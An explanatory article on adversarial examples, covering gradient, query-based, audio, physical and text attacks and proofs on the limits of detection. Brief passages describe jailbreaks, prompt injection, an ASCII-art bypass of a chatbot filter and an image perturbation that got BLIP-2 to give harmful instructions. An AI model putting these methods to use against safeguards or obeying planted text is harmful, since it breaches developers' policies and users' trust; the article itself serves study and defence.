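# Why adversarial attacks on machine-learning systems resist uniform detection and patching

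## What adversarial examples are in images, audio and text

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, which a training procedure has adjusted over many examples. Image classifiers, speech recognisers, modern spam filters and chatbots all work this way. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make such a model handle it wrongly. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of defences against them. The field also covers attackers who corrupt the training data, but an attacker using an adversarial example controls only the input to a model that is already trained and running.

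The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, reproduces it from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Goodfellow and colleagues used GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They computed a faint pattern from the network itself and added it to the picture. The pattern changed each colour value by about one level out of 256, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and a person would take the two pictures for the same one.

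An image classifier can withstand random noise yet fail on a weaker change chosen to mislead it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that named adversarial examples, compared the two on handwritten digits, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes chosen to mislead one small network, averaging 0.058 per pixel, made it misread every digit in its training set. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the digits.

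### The formal definition

Write x for the original input as a list of numbers, y for its correct label, and f(x) for the model's output. The attacker adds a perturbation d, a list of the same length, whose size may not exceed a perturbation budget ε (epsilon):

- untargeted attack: ‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ y, so any wrong answer will do;
- targeted attack: ‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x + d) = t, where t is a wrong answer that the attacker picked beforehand.

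The altered input x + d must also remain a valid input, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. The attack on the panda image succeeded if the classifier gave any label other than "panda". Szegedy and colleagues ran targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label, on another image classifier, AlexNet. They altered a series of photographs so that AlexNet labelled each one "ostrich".

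They also posed the reverse problem of finding the smallest perturbation d that reaches a fixed target. The two versions are related because an attacker with budget ε can succeed exactly when the smallest working perturbation is no larger than ε. Xu and colleagues define the model's robustness at x as the size of the smallest perturbation that causes any error. Computing this size exactly is hard for a large network, and an attack finds a perturbation that works but may not be the smallest. A successful attack therefore proves that the model is weak at that point, while a failed one may mean only that the attacker searched badly.

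The bars around d stand for a measure of distance, and three are in common use. L0 counts how many values changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. Take an image of just four pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 255:

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
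| (2, −2, 2, −2) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (6, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 6 | 6 |

An L∞ budget of 2 allows only the change spread over all four pixels, while an L0 budget of 1 allows only the change concentrated in a single pixel. The difference is much larger in a real picture. A colour image 224 pixels on a side holds 150,528 values, and moving every one of them by one level gives an L∞ distance of 1 but an L2 distance of about 388. The same L2 budget would let an attacker change two values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest alone. A defence that holds under one measure can easily fail under another, so a claim that a model is "robust" means little without a stated measure and budget.

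Real attackers may not respect any such budget. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, argue that researchers chose these limits because they make the mathematics tractable. Computers usually grant permission to change a file entirely or not at all, so an intruder who can alter one pixel can alter them all. A model that fails under a change of one brightness level remains vulnerable when the limit is lifted, but withstanding every change inside a small budget reveals little about how a model would handle an attacker who ignores that budget.

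### Pixels, sound and words

Images suit attackers best because pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can make a slight change to each one and calculate which direction to change it. NIST (2025), the United States' standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that such methods apply directly to images. Physical attacks are harder because a printed pattern must still work when a camera captures it from different distances and angles and in different light. Researchers have managed this by no longer trying to make the changes invisible. One team defeated a road-sign classifier by marking road signs with black and white stickers that drivers can see but have no reason to find suspicious.

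Audio is also a list of nearly continuous numbers, and when a file is fed straight into a speech recogniser, the attack works much as it does for images. NIST cites an attack that turns a recording into a very similar waveform that the recogniser transcribes as any sentence the attacker chooses. Human hearing makes it harder to set a limit on the size of the change, because a loud sound masks a quiet one near it in pitch, and the same numerical change can be inaudible in one passage and obvious in the next. If the attacker has to play the recording aloud, the loudspeaker distorts it, and echoes and background noise mix with it before it reaches the microphone. To survive this, a perturbation usually has to be stronger, which makes it easier to hear.

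Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, because there is nothing halfway between one letter and the next, and a reader can notice any change. Counting the changed characters or words gives a rough L0 distance, but this is a poor measure because inserting "not" changes only one word yet reverses the sentence's meaning, so the model should change its answer. An adversarial change has to preserve the meaning. Typing errors often do, and Xu and colleagues cite work in which inserted typos fooled text classifiers and dialogue systems. NIST describes a chatbot that correctly blocked a forbidden word but supplied the harmful information when the user drew the same word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A reader understands both versions to mean the same thing, even though they share almost no characters.

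Attacks on chatbots broaden the definition further, because often there is no original text to stay close to. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows the planted text instead of its user. The input is still designed to make the model misbehave, but ε no longer applies, and "wrong" now means that the model breached someone's policy rather than chose the wrong label.

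### What the attacker knows and what the defender measures

A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs, called queries, and read the outputs. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) divide this knowledge into four parts, any combination of which an attacker may have: the training data, the model's features, the learning algorithm, and the trained weights. White-box tests are valuable mainly as a worst case, since few outsiders ever see a commercial model's weights.

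Biggio and Roli also point out that a black-box attacker always has some knowledge of the target. If a malware detector classifies programs by their behavior when run, adding code that never executes will not change the result, so the attacker must at least find out what kind of evidence the detector uses. With images this is easy, since everybody knows that the features are the pixels.

An attacker without access to the target model can also build a substitute and attack that. This works if the attack transfers, meaning that an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Transfer was partial in the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues. Examples made for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer caused an error rate of 20.3% in a network with 100 units per layer and 2.7% in a model of a different design.

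A detector is a component meant to distinguish adversarial inputs from ordinary ones and reject them. Its false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly rejects, and a detector that turns away too many honest users is useless however many attacks it catches. A patch is a change to the model, or to the system around it, meant to stop a known attack. The meaningful test of either defence is an adaptive attack, which its designer builds with knowledge of the defence, because stopping an attacker who doesn't know about the defence proves very little.

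Models are usually judged by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs they classify correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A network of the kind Goodfellow and colleagues tested misread about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits. After they shifted pixels by up to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, which leaves a digit readable to a person, it misread 89.4%, so its robust accuracy was at most 10.6%. Every such figure is an upper bound because a better attack could lower it.

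### Repairing a program and repairing a model

Security teams have a settled routine for flaws in ordinary software. Someone finds a flaw, it gets a number in a public catalogue, the vendor corrects the code, and users install the new version. Spring and colleagues give the example of the web server Apache 2.2.31. A scanner that identifies that version can look up the flaw on record, and the owner knows to upgrade. Spring and colleagues use "fix" only for removing the vulnerable code or retiring the system, and "mitigation" for anything that merely makes the flaw harder to exploit, such as filtering incoming traffic.

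The same routine does not work on the panda, because no line of GoogLeNet's code contains the mistake. The code does what its programmers intended. The wrong answer comes from a very large number of weights acting together, and the same weights produce the right answers for other photographs. Changing them to correct one picture shifts the model's output on others, in ways that nobody can see by inspecting the weights. Spring and colleagues write that "we do not know what lines of code to change".

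In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, published a vulnerability note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. CERT/CC attributed the flaw to the algorithm, so no single vendor was responsible, and it notified none. It said it knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, but warned that this makes attacks much harder without guaranteeing protection. It also advised surrounding the model with other protections, as one would with any software.

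Spring and colleagues then asked what would happen if such flaws entered the public catalogue in the normal way. They concluded that every trained model would have an open entry, because as of 2020 all of them could be defeated by an attacker who knew how they were defended. Apple provides at least one apparent counterexample, having closed a catalogued flaw in Face ID, its face-recognition lock, by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple has not released the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the repair removed the weakness or only blocked the one demonstration of it. A system can also be protected without fixing its model. For a printed T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a person detector, Spring and colleagues suggest an infrared camera, because a heat pattern is much harder to produce than an ink one.

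### From spam filters to chatbots

The problem is older than modern neural networks. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful edits could get a spam message past a filter while leaving it readable. Biggio and Roli recount how spammers and filter makers then responded to each other in practice. Spammers misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones. In 2005 they began to put the message inside an attached image, where a text filter could not find it. Filter makers responded with fingerprints of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers added random noise to the images to defeat both. Filter makers then turned to classifiers trained on the images' visual appearance. Image spam declined after that, but spammers moved on to other tricks.

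Two groups independently gave the subject its present form in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013; open copy dated 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used a model's own gradients to search systematically for evasive inputs, and tested this against several widely used kinds of classifier. Szegedy and colleagues did much the same to deep networks, which had recently become the best available systems for image recognition.

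The same weakness now appears in chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes work at Florida International University on BLIP-2, a model of this type. Images with tiny pixel changes nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. In one case, the model responded to an altered picture of a stoplight with instructions for running the light without getting a ticket. The result shows that an image attack can defeat a safeguard on what a model writes, but BLIP-2 is a small model from 2023, so the result doesn't show how today's strongest systems would perform.

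Whether defenders can treat adversarial examples like ordinary software flaws depends on two questions. The first is whether adversarial inputs share a statistical signature that ordinary inputs lack, which one detector could learn to recognise whatever the attack. The second is whether a repair made against one attack also stops later attacks by people who know about the repair.

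## How an attacker finds a perturbation by repeated probing

To mislead a model, an attacker has to find out which input values to raise and which to lower. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give a score. A colour picture 32 pixels on a side holds 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, with some of each, and the model answers "cat" when the score is above zero. The attacker may change each value by at most ε = 8/255, or eight brightness levels.

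To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change takes a little off the score, and together they take off

3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93.

If the attacker tosses a coin for each value instead, about half the changes push the score up and half push it down. They mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only

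√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 0.035.

The two perturbations have the same size under L∞ and under L2, yet one moves the score 55 times as far as the other. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, an aligned perturbation shifts the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. The effect of random noise grows only with the square root of n, so the gap widens as pictures get larger.

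Random testing can therefore make a weak model look safe. If the picture's score is 1, the directed change flips the answer at a little over four brightness levels. A random pattern at the full eight levels needs a shift 29 times the typical one to flip it, and the chance of that on any single try is below 1 in 10^179. Training on random noise can also leave a model vulnerable to directed changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on images with random changes of ±0.25 to each pixel, and it still misread 86.2% of images carrying a directed change of that size.

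The tester's random trials fail because none of them uses the results of earlier ones. An attacker who saw only the score, not the weights, could find the best perturbation with 3,073 queries, one for the original picture and one for each of its 3,072 values. Each query after the first raises one value, and if the score goes up, the attacker lowers that value instead before moving to the next. Each of these queries determines which way to change one value, so the attacker doesn't need to test it again. Most attacks on neural networks are refinements of this procedure.

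### Following the gradient

Near any one input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient is a list with one number for each input value, showing how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is, and developers also use it in training. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass.

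The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes a single step:

1. Run the model on the original input x and compute the loss J for the correct label y.
2. Compute the gradient of J with respect to every input value.
3. Discard the sizes of these numbers and keep only their signs.
4. Move every value by ε in the direction of its sign, and clip anything darker than black or brighter than white.

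The perturbed input is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)). The formula uses only the gradient's sign because an L∞ budget lets each value change by the full ε, independently of the others. To target a specific wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step.

The one-step method is exact on a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network the step is a guess that often works but sometimes misses, because the method takes the slope at one point and assumes it holds all the way to the edge of the budget. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on networks made of many linear pieces and found that the path to the altered image crossed many of them, so the networks were not linear around the input.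 But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner followed the target label's score along the straight line from each original image to an adversarial example and found that it rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold, since a path may cross many pieces whose slopes hardly differ.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, reduces the misses by taking many short steps and measuring the slope again after each one. The attacker starts at a random point inside the budget, moves every value by a small amount α in the direction of its sign, pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and repeats:

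x(next) = clip[x(now) + α · sign(∇J(x(now), y))].

With a budget of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255, for instance, four steps can move the input from its original value to the edge of that budget, and later steps can still reverse an early mistake.

The random start matters more than it may seem. Take a model with two inputs, call the changes to them a and b, and let each lie between −1 and 1. Suppose that the correct label's lead over its nearest rival is

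lead = 0.5 − a·b − 0.2a,

so that the attack succeeds once the lead falls below zero. At the original input both changes are zero. The slope there shows that raising a helps a little and that changing b does nothing, so the fast gradient sign method sets a to 1, leaves b alone, and stops at a lead of 0.3. The model still answers correctly. PGD with steps of 0.5 does better from two different starting points:

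| Start (a, b) | After one step | After two steps | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.6) | (1, 1) | −0.7 |
| (−0.1, −0.3) | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−1, −1) | −0.3 |

Both runs fool the model, and their perturbations are exact opposites, so a filter built to recognise the first would not necessarily recognise the second. If the lead had begun at 0.9, the first run would still have succeeded, but the second would have stopped with the lead at 0.1, in a corner where every small step increases it.

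Real networks have many such local maxima of the loss, where the search can stop. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images of handwritten digits and images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The resulting perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another and about as far apart as random points in the same region, yet they had almost the same loss. The researchers therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find a much better perturbation than PGD does.

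The conjecture concerns the size of the loss, but even a small difference in loss can decide whether the label flips. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) examines four images on which PGD failed after 200 steps from each of 20 starting points, while an attack that targeted the wrong labels one at a time succeeded. Even a long PGD run can therefore miss a working perturbation, though four images chosen for this reason can't show how often that happens. Two attacks with similar overall success may also succeed on different images, so *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that runs four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all four fail.

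### Looking for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner worked on the reverse problem, finding the smallest perturbation d that produces a chosen label t. Their attack minimises

‖d‖² + c · f(x + d),

where the first term is the squared L2 distance and f measures how far the model is from answering t. They compute f from the logits, the raw scores that a classifier produces just before it converts them into probabilities. If Z(i) is the logit of label i, then

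f = max( [largest Z(i) among the other labels] − Z(t), −κ ).

Suppose the target is "dog", with a logit of 3, and "cat" leads with 5. Then f is 2, and the search reduces it to 0 by bringing "dog" level with "cat". If κ (kappa) is 0, f can fall no further, so the search then works only on making the perturbation smaller. If κ is 4, the search continues until "dog" leads by 4. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), an example made with κ = 0 lies right at the decision boundary, where any slight change may restore the correct answer. A larger κ makes the example more robust but requires a larger perturbation.

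The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the search keeps the perturbation small but never reaches the target. If c is too large, the search reaches the target with a larger perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that works, trying a lower value after each success and a higher one after each failure. They ran 20 rounds with 10,000 gradient steps in each, so one adversarial example could take 200,000 steps, compared with one for the fast gradient sign method. They also start from several random points, for the reason illustrated by the two-input model.

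Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on handwritten digits. When f measured the gap between the target and its strongest rival using the final probabilities, the search reached a randomly chosen target 44% of the time. When the same formula used the logits, the search succeeded every time. They attributed the weakness of two other versions to f being almost flat near the original image and very steep near the adversarial one, so that no single value of c works throughout the search. A developer who tested only with the probability version could have mistaken the attack's 56% failure rate for robustness.

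### Searching with only the outputs

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights cannot compute its gradient directly, but can estimate it from the model's outputs. The attacker raises one pixel slightly, then lowers it by the same amount, and records the model's confidence each time. The difference between the two readings gives an estimate of the slope for that pixel. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that one full gradient takes 536,406 queries for Inception-v3, an image classifier that takes pictures 299 pixels on a side. A search may need hundreds of gradients. The paper's attack avoids most of these queries by estimating slopes for only a few pixels at a time and updating those pixels before moving on to others.

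Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, tested all the pixels together. They added a random pattern to the picture and recorded the model's confidence in the target label, then subtracted the same pattern and recorded it again. They weighted each pattern in proportion to the change in confidence, positively if the pattern raised it and negatively if the pattern lowered it. The weighted average of many patterns points roughly along the gradient, and the attacker then takes a PGD step in that direction. Random noise was useless as an attack on the linear model, but it helps estimate the gradient here because even a shift of 0.035 shows whether a pattern raises or lowers the confidence.

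How many queries this takes depends heavily on what the service returns. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with randomly chosen targets and an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels:

| What each query returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

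The paper cites one commercial image service that gave 2,500 free predictions and then charged at least $2.40 per thousand. At that rate, the median attack in the first row costs about $22 and the one in the last row about $6,500. Hiding the scores raised the attacker's bill roughly 300-fold but did not prevent the attack.

In the last row, the attackers made a score from labels. They started with a picture of the target class, which the model already labeled as they wanted, and gradually blended in the original picture. At each stage they made many copies with random noise and counted how often the model still gave the target label. A picture that keeps the label in 90 of 100 noisy copies is further from the boundary than one that keeps it in 55, so the count can substitute for the missing probability.

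Some attacks use scores but never estimate a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the picture with thin vertical stripes, each brighter or darker by ε. The attacker then chooses a square at random, recolours it within the budget, and queries the model. If the correct label's lead shrinks, the attacker keeps the square, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller over time. This random search differs from random testing because every accepted square stays in place while the attacker tries the next one. On ImageNet, the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack of its kind. On some benchmarks it also beat attacks that had full access to the weights, which can happen when a defence has spoiled the gradients without making the model more robust.

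With only the label to go on, most queries teach the attacker nothing, since the label is the same across wide regions. The informative place is the decision boundary, the surface on which the model switches from one answer to another. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a search that walks along it:

1. Start from an image that the model already gets "wrong", which may be pure noise or, for a targeted attack, any picture of the target class.
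2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original picture, and query the model.
3. If the answer is still the wrong label, take a small step towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, otherwise go back, and repeat.

The attack also uses the model's answers to set the length of its steps. Near a flat stretch of boundary, about half the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. The attack shortens its steps if far fewer do and lengthens them if more do. It ends with perturbations about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, but it is slow. On ResNet-50, another image classifier, it ran the model 1.2 million times per picture, against 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for Carlini and Wagner's attack. An attacker who only needs a change that is hard to see can stop much sooner. In one targeted run,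 a picture that began as a Dalmatian looked to a person like nothing but a cat after about 10,000 queries, but the model still labeled it "Dalmatian".

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gets more information from each query than the boundary walk, which discards every failed step even though a failure also shows which side of the boundary a point is on. The attack finds a point on the boundary by binary search, then queries about 100 random points close around it. It averages the directions to these points, counting each as positive or negative according to its label, to approximate the gradient. It then moves in the resulting direction, returns to the boundary by another binary search, and repeats the process with a somewhat larger batch. On ImageNet pictures, the median untargeted change was about 6 brightness levels per colour value (as a root-mean-square average)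 after 1,000 queries and about half a level after 20,000. Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular label, needed much larger changes, with medians of 47 levels after 1,000 queries and 7 after 20,000. Under the L∞ measure, the median targeted change after 20,000 queries was 0.091, nearly twice the budget of 0.05 in the experiment on Inception-v3. The large saving in queries on untargeted attacks therefore can't be assumed for all label-only attacks.

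Work on this setting has continued through 2025 and 2026, mostly to reduce the number of queries needed. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) still describes the old difficulty that the label changes only at the boundary, which confines the search to a narrow region. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) divides current methods into those that use information from a substitute model and those that use only the target's answers. The second group still finds a point on the boundary first and then refines the direction from it, much as the attacks of 2017 and 2019 did. *GuidedRay* (September 2026) addresses how to find promising directions for targeted attacks. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright had already suspected in 2019 that a poor starting image was trapping their targeted search. The basic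 loop has changed little and still produces thousands of similar queries, which a service could in principle watch for.

### Sound, rooms and camera angles

The attack on images works almost unchanged on a model that sorts sounds into a fixed list of classes. *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (2020) applies Carlini and Wagner's original objective to sound classifiers, with the same κ and the same binary choice between target and rivals. A speech recogniser is harder to attack because its output is a whole sentence, and the attacker doesn't know in advance when each letter of the new sentence should occur.

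Carlini and Wagner solved this in 2018 in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, which NIST's taxonomy still cites. They kept the sum of a distance and a weighted loss, but used the loss that developers use to train speech recognisers. This loss adds up the probabilities of every way of aligning a given sentence with the recording. They also limited the perturbation's loudness, measured in decibels relative to the original recording. Each time the search found a perturbation that produced the target sentence, they tightened the limit and continued from that perturbation. The attack worked on files fed directly into the recogniser but failed when a loudspeaker played them across a room.

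To make a perturbation that still works when played in a room or seen through a camera, the attacker includes the resulting distortions in the search. Athalye and colleagues described this method, called expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). At each step, the attacker makes a batch of randomly distorted copies of the current adversarial example, computes a gradient for each copy, and moves along the average gradient. The distortions are simulated camera views for a printed object and simulated rooms for a sound.

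Averaging over camera angles can change which perturbation the search chooses. Suppose the correct label leads by 1 from each of two angles. One pattern cuts the lead by 3 from the first angle but adds 1 to it from the second. Another cuts it by 1.2 from both. An attacker who tested only the first angle would choose the first pattern, which fails from the second angle. The average cuts are 1 and 1.2, so averaging favors the second pattern, which works from both angles. Athalye and colleagues used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from most viewpoints. Such patterns depend on the accuracy of the attacker's simulation and can still fail if it leaves out an effect such as glare or an echo.

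### Swapping letters and words

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, so an attacker can't apply a gradient step to it directly. HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2017) instead uses the gradient to rank possible character swaps. The model receives each character as a list of zeros with a single one marking which character it is. Replacing "a" with "b" changes one entry to zero and another to one, so the difference between the gradients for those two entries estimates how much the swap will raise the loss. One backward pass is enough to rank every possible swap at every position. The attacker makes the highest-ranked swap, queries the model to check the result, and recomputes the gradient, because the swap has changed it. Attackers later used the same kind of ranking to find strings that defeat language-model safeguards.

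TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues (2019), needs only the model's scores. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the model's confidence falls. Starting with the most important word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms, rejects those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to a second model, and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. A review of 20 words would need at most 20 + 20 × 50 = 1,020 queries after the first, far fewer than an image, which has many more places to make a change.

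The constraint on meaning is the difficult part, because another program has to judge whether a change meets it. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris and colleagues examined the output of two synonym attacks, including TextFooler, and found that the substitutions often altered the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they set stricter limits based on human judgements, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Many of the reported successes had therefore changed the text in ways a reader would not accept. Query counts for text attacks are hard to interpret without knowing how strictly the attacker enforced the constraint.

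### What makes one attack different from another

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) takes well-known attacks apart into interchangeable pieces, such as the optimiser and the random restart, which attackers can recombine into new ones. A wider list has to include the circumstances of the attack as well as its algorithm. Changing any of the following can change the perturbation that the search ends with:

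- the input: the slopes differ from one picture to the next, so an attacker normally runs a new search for each, although researchers have also found universal perturbations that work on many inputs;
- the goal: an untargeted search may cross the nearest boundary, while a targeted one has to reach a particular region that may be far away;
- the model: different weights give different gradients, though some examples transfer between models anyway;
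- the distance measure: Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful L∞ perturbations usually shift almost every value by the full ε, while L2 perturbations concentrate large changes on a few pixels;
- the loss: AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD that differ in the loss they climb;
- the starting point: Brendel and colleagues ran their boundary walk ten times on the same image, and it settled into two different perturbations of similar size;
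- the physical channel: an attack through a loudspeaker or a camera needs a different perturbation from an attack on a file;
- the defence faced: defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network that flattens its gradients, cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then got past it every time by working from the logits. Brendel and colleagues, using labels alone, needed a squared distance only 17% larger than on an undefended digit network, and 2.3 times as large on small colour photographs.

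## Proofs about the limits of detection and robustness

A proof can cover every possible detector, including those nobody has built yet, as long as its assumptions hold, whereas an experiment can only show that one detector fails against one attack. The proofs about adversarial examples draw on coding theory, high-dimensional geometry and cryptography. Most doubts about them concern whether real pictures, models and attackers meet their assumptions.

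### Detecting attacks is about as hard as classifying them

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejecting a suspicious picture, though it looks easier, is equivalent to working out what the picture originally showed, apart from differences in computing time and a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

The proof treats a classifier and its detector as a single system, called "the detector" for short, which either labels an input or rejects it. This detector is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

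- it gives the unaltered picture its correct label;
- it either rejects or correctly labels every altered picture within ε of x.

Rejecting an ordinary picture counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything fails the test. Now suppose that a detector is robust on 90% of pictures at distance ε. The theorem guarantees an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust on at least 90% of pictures at distance ε/2. It works on an input z as follows:

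1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, take a picture x on which the detector is robust at ε, and let an attacker change it to z, which is at most ε/2 away. If the detector labels z, the label is correct, because z lies within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search in step 2 can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Call whatever input the search finds w. By the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

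d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector accepts w, and it never mislabels an input it accepts within ε of x, so the label of w is correct. The classifier therefore correctly labels every z within ε/2 of x. This holds for each picture x on which the detector is robust, which proves the theorem.

An example in which the picture is a single number shows why the budget halves. Let the original be 0, a cat, and let ε be 8. Suppose the detector answers "cat" from −3 to 3, rejects everything else up to 8 in either direction, and answers "dog" beyond that. If the attacker moves the input to 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8 and can find only the label "cat". If the attacker moves it to 5, the classifier searches from 1 to 9 and may return "dog".

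Engineers use the same argument for error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 00000 and 1 as 11111. A receiver who gets any mixture of digits knows that something went wrong, so the code detects up to four flipped digits. The receiver can also correct up to two by choosing the nearer valid word. In Tramèr's construction, the inputs that the detector accepts correspond to the valid words.

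Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector labels an input only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it, and otherwise rejects the input. Suppose an attacker moves x to some z within ε, and the detector gives z a wrong label. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier must give it that same wrong label. But the classifier is right everywhere within ε/2 of x, so this can't happen. The detector can still produce false positives, since it may reject any ordinary picture on which the classifier was not robust.

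### What fourteen published detectors implied

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. One is for a detector with 90% robust accuracy against L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, and the other is for an ordinary classifier with the same accuracy at up to 4/255. Specialists would immediately doubt the classifier, because the best known result at 4/255 without extra training data was about 79%. By the theorem, the detector would yield such a classifier, so it deserves the same doubt.

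The resulting classifier is impractical because step 2 searches a region of 3,072 dimensions for an input that a neural network accepts, and no known method does this reliably in a reasonable time. One objection is therefore that robust classifiers may be easy to build if they are allowed to be this slow. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness, and that the main obstacle seems to be a lack of data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training pictures and falls short only on new ones. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, so it would be a breakthrough even if it were slow. This reply rests on experience with current methods and is not part of the proof.

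Tramèr then examined 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he added them up to get a cautious estimate. One CIFAR-10 detector wrongly rejected up to 20% of ordinary pictures, missed up to 19% of attacks and misclassified 5% of ordinary pictures, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier better than the best one known. Some of the comparisons were:

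| Pictures and detector's budget | Robust accuracy the detector implied | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

The detector tested at 8/255 is one of the two whose results implied nothing remarkable. The ImageNet detector in the table is one of the twelve, but it beat the best classifier by only two percentage points, so "breakthrough" describes some of the twelve much better than others. The strangest claim, which is not in the table, concerned handwritten digits. The attack budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could have turned a 3 into an 8. Most designers had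 tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors with adaptive attacks.

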